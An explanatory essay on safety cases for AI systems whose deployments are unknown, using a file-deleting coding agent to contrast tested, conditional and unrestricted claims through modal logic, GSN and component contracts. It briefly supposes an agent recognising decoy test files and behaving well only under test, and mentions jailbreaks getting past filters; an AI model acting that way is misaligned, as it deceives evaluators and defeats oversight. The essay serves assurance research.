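# Assumption-free and conditional claims in safety cases for AI systems whose deployments are unknown

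## What a safety case claims, and why the deployment of an AI model is hard to describe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated context. Engineers write one before a decision to build, license or operate something that could hurt people, and a reviewer checks it before the decision-makers see it. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and it later spread to aviation, railways, chemical plants and self-driving vehicles. AI developers took it up only recently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research topic in 2024.

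Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with fixed design rules. After a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that a company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail. A safety case makes the developer responsible for working this out. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

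### The parts of the argument

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which requires a valid, clear and convincing argument that the equipment or service is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry keeps an older wording that ends with "operating environment". The British Standards Institution (BSI) follows the same pattern in its vocabulary for automated vehicles, whose *safety case* entry (2023) refers to a specific application in a specific operating environment.

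The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safety case never claims that nothing will go wrong. A system's operating environment is all the external conditions, natural and induced, that act on it at a given moment. Under the Ministry's approach, equipment operators start from the safety case that came with the purchase and may write a separate one where their own use differs.

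Safety engineers distinguish claims, evidence and arguments within a safety case, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines each plainly. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, such as the statement that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts that support a claim, such as test results, simulations or other data. An argument is the rule that connects evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim they support.

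Arguments also rest on assumptions, which are statements they use but do not establish. If a developer argues that a model is safe because a filter stops dangerous requests, the argument assumes that users will not find a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past the filter. If the assumption is false, the claim may still be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it.

Buhl and colleagues apply this to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They list four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective can be numerical. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They insist that the author specify the scope, which is the range of conditions under which the safety case holds. It should cover the system, the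 intended deployment, the changes that would call for a new safety case, any time limit, any excluded uses, and the assumptions.

The scope should mostly describe the deployment context, which is everything outside the system that affects whether it does harm: users, tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. Buhl and colleagues describe safeguards as part of the system, but when a model's deployments are unknown, it is safer to count safeguards as context, because someone who installs the model elsewhere may leave them out.

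### A railway signal and a general-purpose model

Railway safety cases are written for a known context. Ireland's railway regulator, the CRR, sets out its requirements in its *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*. An applicant must identify the equipment precisely, including its position on the network, version numbers and modification status. The applicant must also define the equipment's boundaries and interfaces with the rest of the railway and the environmental conditions of design and operation. Every chapter must state its constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats. This is laborious for a new signal, but an engineer can do it because the signal stays in one place and exchanges messages with identifiable equipment.

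The railway industry writes some safety arguments before it knows where the equipment will be installed. The European standard for signalling electronics, published in Britain as BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), distinguishes generic products and generic applications from specific applications, and has separate provisions for the safety case of a specific application. Railways in different countries can avoid duplicated work by accepting one another's approval of a generic product, but they do not accept one another's approval of a specific installation. In Ireland, the CRR lets an applicant refer to the generic safety case, but the applicant needs an application-specific case to get permission to put the equipment into service.

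A company that releases a general-purpose AI model is in roughly the position of the firm that makes the generic signal part. But somebody writes a safety argument for the signal's specific use before trains rely on it. People the model's developer doesn't know connect it to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and command lines the developer never saw, and few of them will write any safety argument for that use.

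Lee and colleagues write that older safety cases could rely on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Language models do not reliably have any of these. A model's risks shift when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) or changes its scaffolding (the software that surrounds it and gives it tools, memory and instructions), and its developer does not know the context in which it will be used. Lee and colleagues also describe a problem for companies that build products on another firm's model. Such a company does not control the model, which may change without notice, so its customers may end up using a different system from the one it tested.

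Buhl and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties in a footnote to their definition, where they say that the relevant context for frontier AI will often be widespread deployment, in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. They consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one. They suggest either narrowing the scope by writing safety cases for particular applications, or hoping that assessment methods improve enough to keep the scope broad. Developers want a broad scope for commercial reasons, and society would want it too, provided that the assurance is real.

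Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a broad scope, for an imagined model that anyone with a free online account can use. It rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Such an argument suits an unknown deployment well because the model lacks the ability wherever it is used. But better scaffolding and further training can make a model more capable, so the sketch includes a buffer. It allows for one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus some additional training. Once users exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The buffer does not limit what people connect the model to, which matters more once a model is capable enough to do damage. Buhl and colleagues expect models to reach that point, and they do not think inability arguments will remain the main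 kind.

Feakins and colleagues are more critical of AI safety cases as a whole. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the practice, which runs from the first design decision until the system is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues complain that in the AI literature, a model counts as safe because its developer looked for problems at release and found none. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do ask developers to build the safety case during development and update it afterwards. But it is especially relevant where deployments are unknown, because a good design decision may protect people even in settings that nobody foresaw or searched for bad behaviour.

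### One claim about a coding agent, read three ways

One example is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, write files and run commands on a computer to complete programming tasks. Its user assigns it a folder, called the workspace, and its developer claims that it never deletes files outside that folder. The claim is short, and it matters because users could otherwise lose files they want to keep.

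Suppose the developer tested the coding agent in a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. It may be a simulation or a supervised trial in the real world. For the coding agent, it could be a disposable virtual machine that holds an invented software project and some decoy files, with no route to the developer's real network. The testers choose the tasks and vary them, a monitor logs each file operation, and a supervisor can halt a run. Afterwards the testers keep the logs and the exact version of everything that ran, and record the risks the set-up did not cover.

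For Singh and colleagues, an AI sandbox is distinctive because it comprises the whole experiment around the system. A simulator, which imitates some part of the world, or a locked-down container is at most one component. A benchmark has a similar purpose, but it fixes a set of tasks and a scoring method so that people can compare systems. The word "sandbox" also has other uses. In computer security, it means a restriction on what a program may access, while a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement under which an authority supervises a limited trial. The security and AI meanings are easy to confuse in the case of the coding agent, because its user may well run it inside a security sandbox after its developer has tested it inside an AI sandbox.

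On the narrowest reading, the claim covers only what happened in testing, for example that the agent deleted no file outside its workspace in 2,000 tasks. This is the tested claim. It is true if the monitor worked and nobody tampered with the logs, and nothing that happens later on a customer's laptop can make it false. But it also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't delete such files on that laptop.

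The conditional claim is that the agent deletes no files outside its workspace on any computer where the operating system blocks it from writing there. On Unix-like systems, deleting a file requires writing to the folder that lists it, so the block also prevents deletion. The claim covers computers that the developer has never seen, and it hardly depends on the model, because the block would stop a careless or malicious agent too. The condition needs to be stated carefully, however. If the user has given the agent a password for an online storage account, the agent can delete files there with a network request, which a block on local writes will not stop. The developer must either add a condition about such accounts or specify that "files" means files on the local disk.

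Finally, the unrestricted claim is that the agent never deletes a file outside its workspace on any computer, with any tools, under any instructions. A single counterexample refutes it. For example, a user might install a tool called "tidy up" that empties a shared folder, and the agent might call it with no information about what it does.

All three claims fit the developer's original sentence, but the difference between them matters to anyone who relies on it. An office manager might give the agent administrator rights on a machine with access to the company's shared drive. The tested claim helps her only if her office resembles the test machine in the respects that matter, which nobody has checked. The conditional claim does not apply, because administrator rights typically let a program past the block. She needs the unrestricted claim, which 2,000 clean runs do not establish.

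### Three meanings of "valid"

People who dispute such claims often misunderstand each other because "valid" has different meanings for the structure of an argument, a proposition and a measurement. Buhl and colleagues quite naturally use the word in several senses within one paper, and the Ministry of Defence uses it in its definition of a safety case.

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to check for this kind of validity by checking that the smaller claims together imply the objective. For example, one could argue that the coding agent cannot delete files outside the workspace because no program under the block can do so and the agent runs under the block. This argument is still valid on the office manager's machine, but the premise that the agent runs under the block is false there.

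Logicians also call a proposition valid when it holds in every context. "If nothing on this computer can delete files outside the workspace, the agent deletes none there" is valid. It holds even on badly configured computers, because a conditional counts as true when its "if" part is false. Without that condition, the claim that the agent deletes no files outside its workspace is valid only if something about the agent guarantees it in every context. When Buhl and colleagues write of the scope in which a safety case is valid, they use the word in a weaker sense, to mean that the safety case holds under the conditions its author has listed.

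In measurement, a test result has external validity to the degree that it holds outside the test. Judging whether 2,000 clean runs on a virtual machine predict clean runs on an accountant's laptop, for example, takes evidence about both settings, which the form of an argument cannot provide. Readers may mistake "the evaluation was valid", which may mean only that the test measured what its designers intended, for "the property is valid", which means that the property holds everywhere.

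There are three positions on what a safety case can show when nobody can list a model's users and tools in advance. One is that every safety claim is relative to a stated context, so developers should state their assumptions and claim nothing beyond them. Another is that some properties can be proved for every environment, because the proof depends only on how the system is built. The third is that passing tests gives little evidence about untested settings, and that stating assumptions carefully does not make up for the missing evidence.

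## The logic of claims with and without hypotheses

The three positions disagree about whether anyone is entitled to make a safety claim without assumptions. Logicians have an exact account of what such a claim involves. It comes from type theory, a family of formal systems in which a proof is an object one can build and check, and from modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". Logicians developed this account for mathematics and programming languages, but it also helps to distinguish the tested, conditional and unrestricted claims about the coding agent.

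### Propositions and judgements

In *On the Meanings of the Logical Constants*, a published set of lectures he gave in Siena in 1983, the logician Per Martin-Löf separates propositions from judgements. A proposition is something that can be true, such as "the coding agent deletes no files outside its workspace". A judgement is an assertion, most commonly that some proposition is true. Sterling (2015), in *Remark on the Hypothetical Judgment*, describes a proposition as a mathematical object and a judgement as an act. Simmons and Toninho (2012), in *Constructive Provability Logic*, point out that people prove judgements, not propositions, so "proving A" is shorthand for proving that A is true.

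This distinction matters for safety cases because a judgement needs grounds. In his *Tarski Lectures* (2012), Martin-Löf argues that a person has the right to assert something only after justifying it, even if it happens to be correct. Suppose that the coding agent will never delete an outside file on any computer. A developer who guesses this is correct but has no grounds for the judgement, so a safety reviewer should not accept the claim.

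Judging that A is a proposition is another kind of judgement, and it must come before asking whether A is true. For Sterling, it means understanding what would verify A. The developer's original sentence about the coding agent arguably isn't a proposition in this sense until the developer settles which files the sentence covers.

A categorical judgement stands on its own, while a hypothetical judgement depends on hypotheses. Logicians write a hypothetical judgement as

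B₁ true, …, Bₙ true ⊢ A true

and read it as "A is true whenever B₁ to Bₙ are all true". They often abbreviate the list on the left to Γ. Martin-Löf, in a passage that Sterling quotes, explains a hypothetical proof as one that becomes a proof of the conclusion when someone adds proofs of the hypotheses. Sterling compares it to a proof with a hole in it. On this strict reading, the rest of the proof must stay the same whatever goes into the hole. This suits a developer who will never meet most customers, because the developer can write the proof once and leave each customer to fill the hole.

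Simmons and Toninho list three principles that govern hypotheses in ordinary logic:

- Hypothesis: anyone who assumes A may conclude A.
- Weakening: anyone may add further hypotheses to a proof without spoiling it.
- Substitution: anyone who can prove a hypothesis may put the proof in its place, and the hypothesis then drops off the list.

Besides substitution, we can discharge a hypothesis by moving it into the claim. If B is true under the hypothesis A, then "if A, then B" is true without that hypothesis. Logicians write the conditional as A ⊃ B, so the step goes from Γ, A true ⊢ B true to Γ ⊢ A ⊃ B true.

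### Truth in every context

Frank Pfenning and Rowan Davies built on Martin-Löf's work in *A Judgmental Reconstruction of Modal Logic* (2001). They define a judgement that A is valid, using only truth and hypotheses. Kürbis (2020), in *A Sketch of a Proof-Theoretic Semantics for Necessity*, restates the definition:

- If · ⊢ A true, then A valid.
- If A valid, then Γ ⊢ A true.

The dot stands for an empty list of hypotheses, and Γ can be any list. If one can prove A from no hypotheses, then A is valid and one may use it in any context. In *Slicing and dicing validity*, Simmons (2011) describes validity as unconditional truth. In the lecture notes *A Judgmental Reconstruction of Modal Logic (S4)*, Brigitte Pientka (2025) contrasts truth "here and now" with validity "forever and everywhere".

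Validity in this sense requires a proof. The philosopher John Burgess distinguishes it from a second sense, in which a statement is valid if no interpretation makes it false. The claim that the coding agent would never delete an outside file, whatever computer it runs on, may be valid only in the second sense. If nobody can prove the claim, nobody has the right to put it in a safety case as assumption-free.

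Some assumptions are supposed to hold everywhere, and others describe only the situation at hand. Pfenning and Davies keep them apart by dividing the hypotheses into two zones:

Δ; Γ ⊢ A true

The global zone Δ contains propositions assumed to be valid, and the local zone Γ contains propositions assumed to be true here. For the coding agent, "this laptop blocks writes outside the workspace" belongs in Γ. "Deleting a file requires writing to the folder that lists it" belongs in Δ if the developer assumes it holds on every computer in question.

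The zones make it possible to state the rule for the symbol □, which turns the judgement that A is valid into a proposition, □A, or "necessarily A":

If Δ; · ⊢ A true, then Δ; Γ ⊢ □A true.

To conclude □A, one must prove A from the global assumptions alone, with the local zone empty. One may then use □A alongside any local facts. Another rule lets one add A to the global zone once □A is proved. The symbol is convenient because, as *Contextual Modal Type Theory* (Nanevski, Pfenning and Pientka, 2005) explains, propositions, unlike judgements, can be parts of larger propositions, such as "if necessarily A, then B".

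The logician Dag Prawitz published an older rule in 1965, which permitted □A when every assumption behind A began with □. Kürbis objects that this is circular as a definition, since one must already understand □ to apply it. Pfenning and Davies's rule avoids the problem and is also easy to check. A reviewer can reject a claim about every deployment if its proof uses any local facts.

Two laws follow from these rules:

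- □A ⊃ A
- □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ □A ⊃ □B

By the law □A ⊃ A, whatever holds necessarily also holds here. By the other law, □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (□A ⊃ □B), if a conditional and its antecedent both hold necessarily, so does its consequent. To prove this law, we assume □(A ⊃ B) and □A, and use them to put A ⊃ B and A into the global zone. B then follows with the local zone empty, so the rule for □ yields □B.

The formula A ⊃ □A is not a law, and Nanevski and colleagues show why an attempt to prove it fails. One assumes A locally and tries to derive □A, but the rule for □ requires a proof of A with the local zone empty, so the assumption A is no longer available. The formula is easily confused with the rule because both end in □A. The rule requires a proof of A that uses no local assumptions, whereas the formula would require only that A be true here.

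### The coding agent, step by step

Let Safe be the proposition that neither the coding agent nor any program it starts deletes a file on the local disk outside the workspace. Let h be the proposition that the operating system blocks the agent, and every program it starts, from writing outside the workspace. For Unix-like systems, the developer can argue as follows.

1. h true ⊢ h true. This is the hypothesis principle.
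2. h true ⊢ Safe true. Deleting a file requires writing to its folder, and under h no such write can succeed outside the workspace.
3. · ⊢ h ⊃ Safe true. The hypothesis h has moved into the claim.
4. · ⊢ □(h ⊃ Safe) true. The local zone was already empty, so the rule for □ applies.

The conditional h ⊃ Safe is therefore assumption-free in the logician's sense, although Safe is not. The conditional holds on any customer's computer by the law □A ⊃ A. If the customer confirms that the block is on, h is true there and Safe follows. The office manager with administrator rights cannot establish h, so she cannot use the conditional to derive Safe.

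The developer cannot conclude □Safe, because the rule for □ requires · ⊢ Safe true and the developer has proved only h true ⊢ Safe true. By the law about conditionals, □Safe would follow from □(h ⊃ Safe) and □h, but □h means that the block is on wherever the agent runs, and some users will turn it off. The developer would need a different argument that does not assume h, perhaps one about how the agent is built.

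Steps 3 and 4 only move h from one side of the ⊢ sign to the other. This adds no information about the agent, but it changes what the developer is asserting. If the developer asserts □(h ⊃ Safe) instead of asserting Safe on the strength of h, they no longer have to vouch for a setting on other people's computers. They vouch only for the connection between the setting and the result, which they are in a position to know.

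Test results, such as the 2,000 clean runs, come from observation rather than from a rule of logic, and they enter the argument in the local zone, as facts about the testers' machine. Let o be the proposition that the agent has deleted nothing outside its workspace on that machine. The testers can derive o and whatever follows from it, but they cannot derive □o, because the rule for □ empties the local zone, which removes o. Going from o to □o would be an instance of A ⊃ □A.

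More tests do not change this. Two million runs would put many more entries in the local zone, but the rule would still remove them all. Extra runs may well be a good reason to expect safe behaviour on similar machines, but that reason is statistical and does not use the rule for □.

A developer might reply that a test record is not local, because it will always be true everywhere that this version of the agent passed these 2,000 tasks on this machine in this week. That is correct, so the developer can put the record, r, in the global zone and use □r. But to derive □Safe, the developer also needs □(r ⊃ Safe), which means that wherever the agent runs, its having passed those tests guarantees that it is safe there. A sceptic about testing denies this premise. The logic cannot settle whether the premise is true, but it does make clear that this is what the two sides should argue about.

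### Validity relative to a context

Between truth on one machine and truth everywhere, there is a useful middle form. Nanevski and colleagues define what it is for A to be valid relative to a context Ψ, where Ψ is a fixed list of hypotheses:

If Δ; Ψ ⊢ A true, then Δ; Γ ⊢ A valid[Ψ].

The proof may use the hypotheses in Ψ and the global assumptions, but not the local facts in Γ. When Ψ is empty, this is ordinary validity. To use the result somewhere, one must prove every hypothesis in Ψ from the facts that hold there.

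For example, suppose the developer wants a stronger claim, Safe⁺, that also covers files in online storage accounts. This requires a further hypothesis, n, that the agent has no way to access those accounts. If Safe⁺ follows from h and n, then it is valid relative to the context h, n. A customer who has switched on the block but left a storage password in the workspace can supply h but not n, so they cannot conclude Safe⁺.

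This does not let anyone prove more than before. Nanevski and colleagues note that A is valid relative to B₁, …, Bₘ exactly when the conditional B₁ ⊃ … ⊃ Bₘ ⊃ A is valid. In later lecture notes, *Contextual Modal Type Theory* (2025), Pientka sketches a short derivation connecting the two. The difference is in how people use the result. In Pientka's rules, the user supplies a substitution, which pairs each hypothesis in Ψ with its own evidence. For a safety case, this would resemble a form with one line for each assumption, which the customer must complete before relying on the claim.

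Nanevski and colleagues write [Ψ]A for the proposition that A is valid relative to Ψ, and they list several formulas that their rules can or cannot prove. Some of these formulas correspond to things developers and customers might want to do. In the table, c is the proposition that the agent runs in the vendor's standard container (a packaged environment for running software), and k is any further condition.

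| Formula | Provable? | Meaning for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| [h]Safe ⊃ [h, k]Safe | Yes | Adding a condition does not spoil the claim. |
| [c](c ⊃ h) ⊃ ([h]Safe ⊃ [c]Safe) | Yes | If the container always brings the block with it, the developer may ask for the container instead of the block. |
| (c ⊃ h) ⊃ [h]Safe ⊃ [c]Safe | No, in general | If the container brings the block with it only at this office, the developer may not do so. |
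| Safe ⊃ [k]Safe | No, in general | Safety on one machine does not establish safety wherever k holds. |

The two rows about containers show an easy mistake to make. Suppose a firm's administrator has configured every container in the office to block outside writes. Within that office, "it runs in the container" is a good reason to conclude that the agent is safe. If the firm publishes this as general advice, it will mislead readers whose containers have no such block. The inference holds generally only if containers block outside writes regardless of anything particular to that office.

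Kürbis similarly treats □ as necessity relative to assumptions, and notices the awkward consequence that everything is necessary relative to a contradiction. If a developer's list of assumptions is inconsistent, any safety claim is valid relative to it. A long list could become inconsistent by accident. For example, one team might require that the agent can write nothing outside the workspace, while another requires that it keep its log in a system folder. No customer could satisfy both, so no customer would be harmed by relying on the claim properly, but the document might seem to establish a strong result. A reviewer should therefore ask for at least one real configuration that meets the whole list.

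### Choosing the possible worlds

Logicians often explain □ in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. On this reading, □A is true if A is true in every world that is possible relative to the current one. In a safety case, a world would be a deployment, meaning a particular computer with its user, tools, permissions and data.

Nanevski and colleagues reason that nobody can list all possible worlds, so they require a proof of A in a world about which they assume nothing except the global assumptions in Δ. This approach is attractive when deployments are unknown. A proof that uses no fact about a particular deployment also covers deployments that nobody has thought of, so the developer does not have to list them all.

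But the global assumptions still restrict which worlds count. Step 2 of the coding-agent argument relied on how Unix-like systems delete files. Windows can let a program delete a file it has the right to delete, even if the program may not otherwise change the folder. The "everywhere" in □(h ⊃ Safe) therefore means "on every Unix-like system", although the formula doesn't show this. Anyone who reads the formula without the assumptions will think the developer has proved more than it has.

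The problem is worse when a developer does list the deployments and checks them one at a time. Simmons and Toninho give an example with three worlds, α, β and γ. From α one can reach β and γ, from β only γ, and from γ nothing. In one of their systems, a person at γ can prove that nothing is possible by looking up the worlds that γ leads to and finding none. If γ is then changed to lead to itself, the proof fails. They contrast this with a system by the logician Alex Simpson, in which proofs survive when such connections are added because they never depend on a complete list of connections.

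Suppose a developer checks the coding agent on a laptop, a build server and a hosted service, and concludes that it is safe in every deployment. The conclusion may be correct for those three, but if a customer installs the agent on a hospital workstation, the proof does not cover that deployment. The developer assumed that every deployment would be one of the three. Because this assumption is built into the choice of worlds, reviewers who look only at the list of hypotheses will miss it. The developer should state it in Ψ, so that the hospital can see that the claim does not apply to its workstation.

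### From the logic to a safety case

Logicians developed these systems for other uses. Nanevski and colleagues apply theirs to functional programming and to logical frameworks, which are systems for writing down other logics. *Principal-Centric Reasoning in Constructive Authorization Logic* (Garg, 2009) presents a related system for computer security, which relates reasoning to the beliefs of particular parties, and formally connects it to a logic of □. Applying the logic to the coding agent takes some steps that the logic does not justify.

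The logic permits the move from h ⊢ Safe to □(h ⊃ Safe), does not make A ⊃ □A valid, and gives the rules for using a claim relative to Ψ. Everything about computers comes from the application, including the decisions to treat a deployment as a context and a test observation as a local fact, and the claim in step 2 that the block prevents deletion. A reviewer who accepts every rule of the logic can still reject step 2, for instance because the block has a bug, and more logic cannot settle that engineering dispute.

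Even a proof with no hypotheses depends on its definitions. Safe covers only deletions by the agent and the programs it starts. Suppose the agent asks a clean-up service that was on the computer before it arrived to empty a shared folder. The service deletes the files, but the agent didn't start the service, so Safe is still true and the proof is correct. The user, who has lost her files, would reasonably say that the developer defined safety too narrowly.

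The proof depends on its rules as well as its hypotheses. Sterling discusses rules that logicians justify by checking every way someone could have established the premise. Such a rule can fail if a new way is added. This does not happen in Martin-Löf's type theory, because he fixes in advance what counts as establishing each proposition. But the rule that a deletion involves a write to the folder rests on an inspection of the operating system's existing ways to delete a file, and a future version might add another. A claim that was assumption-free when the developer proved it could then be false, even though no listed hypothesis had failed.

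The comparison is also limited because real safety arguments are usually defeasible, meaning that new information can undermine the conclusion without showing any premise to be false. Suppose the 2,000 clean runs give the developer good reason to expect clean runs on similar machines. The developer then discovers that the decoy files had the word "decoy" in their names, so the agent may have recognised the test. The runs still happened, but they now give less reason to expect clean runs elsewhere. The logic of □ cannot represent this, because by the weakening principle, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. The developer could add a hypothesis that nothing gave the test away, but there will be other exceptions that nobody has thought to exclude.

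Some logicians have tried to build this kind of vulnerability into type theory. Primiero's *Constructive contextual modal judgments for reasoning from open assumptions* introduces a weaker judgement, "true up to refutation". One may assume A as long as nobody has refuted it, and what follows from A has only this weaker status. Primiero reserves □ for judgements with no refutable conditions left. The weaker judgement is closer to how engineers treat an assumption such as "users will not find a jailbreak", which they rely on until someone finds one.

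Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, gives trust in a program its own symbol, T. If someone has verified A, then A is trusted, so A ⊃ TA is a law. The converse, TA ⊃ A, is not a law, because a program that people trust on good grounds may still fail. This reverses the pattern for □, where □A ⊃ A is a law and A ⊃ □A is not. A tester's evidence seems to fit T better than □, since it gives people grounds for relying on the agent but doesn't guarantee what the agent will do.

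However, one optional principle in Pezlar's logic is too strict for a safety case. The principle is that nobody can trust a contradiction, and together with the other rules, it implies that whatever is trusted cannot be false. Developers would have to leave it out, since they sometimes have good grounds for trusting a system that later turns out to be unsafe.

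## The view that every safety claim is relative to a stated context

The developer of the coding agent can prove □(h ⊃ Safe) but not □Safe, and many safety engineers would not see this as a gap. In their view, safety is a relation between a system and its surroundings, since both affect whether anyone comes to harm. A command that empties a folder does no damage on a disposable virtual machine but a great deal on a hospital's file server. "The agent is safe" is therefore incomplete, like "the station is nearby", and cannot be proved or refuted until someone says where.

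Safety engineers at the University of York apply this view to frontier AI in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). They distinguish downstream work, which examines an AI system in a specific setting and for a defined purpose, from upstream work, which examines what a model can do without considering any particular deployment. They call the upstream work essential but want it to be one part of a larger argument that also covers the system the model goes into and the people that system affects.

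Habli and colleagues also suggest that upstream claims have a context, since even an inability argument assumes a role for the model. For example, a developer might claim that its model does not make it much easier for a non-expert to develop a known biological threat than it would be by other means. They note that this claim can be read as treating the model as a publicly accessible source of knowledge, or a search tool. The claim does not cover the same model in control of laboratory equipment.

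### Writing the context into the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. It is common in high-risk industries, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The Safety-Critical Systems Club in England publishes the standard for it. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) ties assurance cases, which include safety cases, to "a defined application in a defined environment", as the Ministry of Defence does.

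GSN has six main elements. The table shows how a firm might use them to argue that the coding agent is safe on the firm's own laptops.

| Element | What the author puts there | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The agent deletes no file on the local disk outside its workspace. |
| Context | The setting, or the meaning of a term | Release 4 of the agent, on the firm's Unix-like laptops |
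| Strategy | How smaller goals add up to a larger one | Argue from the operating system's block on outside writes. |
| Justification | Why the strategy is reasonable | On these laptops, deleting a file requires writing to the folder that lists it. |
| Assumption | A statement left without support | Users run the agent without administrator rights. |
| Solution | A pointer to evidence | The settings report from each laptop |

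The strategy splits the main goal into two smaller ones: that the block is on whenever the agent runs, and that no program can write past it. The settings reports support the first goal. The firm could support the second with a log of attempted writes that all failed.

Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a software manual, describes a GSN assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, and the safety consultancy Adelard explains that an author may use one where another party will deal with the matter. When the SCSC translates GSN into a more general modelling language, it marks assumptions as "assumed" and justifications as "axiomatic". This distinction roughly matches the one between the local and global zones in the previous section, where users' administrator rights may vary from laptop to laptop but the link between deleting and writing holds on all of them. However, GSN has no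 counterpart to the rule for □, so the notation does not prevent an author from drawing a general conclusion from a local fact.

Context boxes can also hide assumptions. "On the firm's Unix-like laptops" limits the claim, but it does not require anyone to check that a given laptop belongs to the firm or runs a Unix-like system. The SCSC's guidance lists misuse of context among the common errors in GSN diagrams.

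### Contracts between components

A firm that builds a product from other companies' parts has to work out whether one part provides what another part assumes. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, adapt a method from computer science for this purpose. Each component has a contract, which is a finite set of assumptions paired with a guarantee:

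K = ({A₁, …, Aₙ}, G)

The component's developer must show that G holds if the component's environment satisfies every assumption. The environment is everything outside the component, including the other components. In the terms of the previous section, G is valid relative to the context A₁, …, Aₙ.

To combine components, engineers show that each assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from an assumption about the surroundings of the whole system. McGeorge and Glomsrud call such an implication a refinement and require a separate argument for each one. Their example system has three components, and its safety argument has eight modules: one for the system, one for each component and four for the refinements. If a firm replaces a component, it can revise only the modules for the new component and the refinements that involve it. This would help companies that build on a language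 model, since the model may change several times a year.

Suppose a firm runs the coding agent in a container from another vendor. As before, h is the block on outside writes, n is the lack of access to online storage accounts, and Safe⁺ is the stronger claim that covers those accounts too. Let a mean that the agent runs without administrator rights. The contracts are:

- Agent: ({h, n}, Safe⁺)
- Container: ({a}, h)

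The firm's account policy ensures a, so the container guarantees h, which is one of the agent's two assumptions. The other assumption, n, concerns storage accounts, which neither the container nor the account policy covers. The firm can therefore claim at most ({a, n}, Safe⁺) for the combination.

If the firm overlooks n and claims ({a}, Safe⁺), a user who leaves a storage password in the workspace may lose her online files. The agent and the container would both have met their contracts, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The firm could add a network filter whose guarantee implies n, or tell users plainly to keep storage passwords away from the agent.

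The link between the container and the agent also needs checking. The vendor may promise a block that covers only programs inside the container, while the agent's contract requires one that covers every program the agent starts. If the agent can start a program outside the container, the vendor's guarantee does not imply the contract's assumption, even though the term "the block" appears in both documents.

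### Conditional claims in AI safety cases

In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that AI safety cases most commonly make conditional claims and support them with empirical evidence, often because nobody can establish how safe a system is in real deployments. They argue that AI safety claims have to be conditional, and they classify claims by what the safety is supposed to depend on.

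A constrained claim holds within stated limits, for instance when authorised employees give the system text from internal sources. An envelope-constrained claim adds that the system detects when it has left its limits and then moves to a safe state, perhaps by stopping or handing over to a person. A capability-limited claim depends on the system being unable to do something. For these claims, Lee and colleagues distinguish controls around the model, such as a list of permitted tools, from limits within the model. If a filter produces the system's refusals, the claim depends on a control that a customer may leave out.

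The taxonomy also includes absolute claims, which assert that a system is acceptably safe without comparing it to another system. But Lee and colleagues still specify a task and a setting in their example, a claim that a system is acceptably safe "for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments".

A safety claim needs more than stated conditions, and the studies in the review often left out the rest. Some claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many did not say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release. This is a serious weakness in this approach, because a conditional claim is useful only while somebody knows that its conditions hold.

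Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, offer a standard for the reasoning itself. It is called Natural Language Deductivism, and it lies between everyday argument and formal proof. A safety case is sound by this standard if it meets two conditions:

1. Every deductive step is logically valid.
2. Every inductive step, which makes its conclusion probable rather than certain, reaches a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance.

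To meet the condition on deductive steps, authors often have to write down a side-claim they had taken for granted. Barrett and colleagues use a hypothetical safety case in which the developer promises to detect any new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer supports this with separate claims about monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. These claims imply the seven-day limit only when combined with the side-claim that each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Once this is written down, a reviewer can ask whether there might be a delay between activities.

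Inductive steps need side-claims too. The developer in the example has successfully tested its emergency shutdown, but the test supports the claim about real shutdowns only if it was representative of real conditions. In practice, for example, staff might not follow the procedure when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money. For the coding agent, the corresponding side-claim is that the virtual machine is like customers' computers in the respects that matter. Under Natural Language Deductivism, the developer must state this side-claim, but stating it provides no evidence for it.

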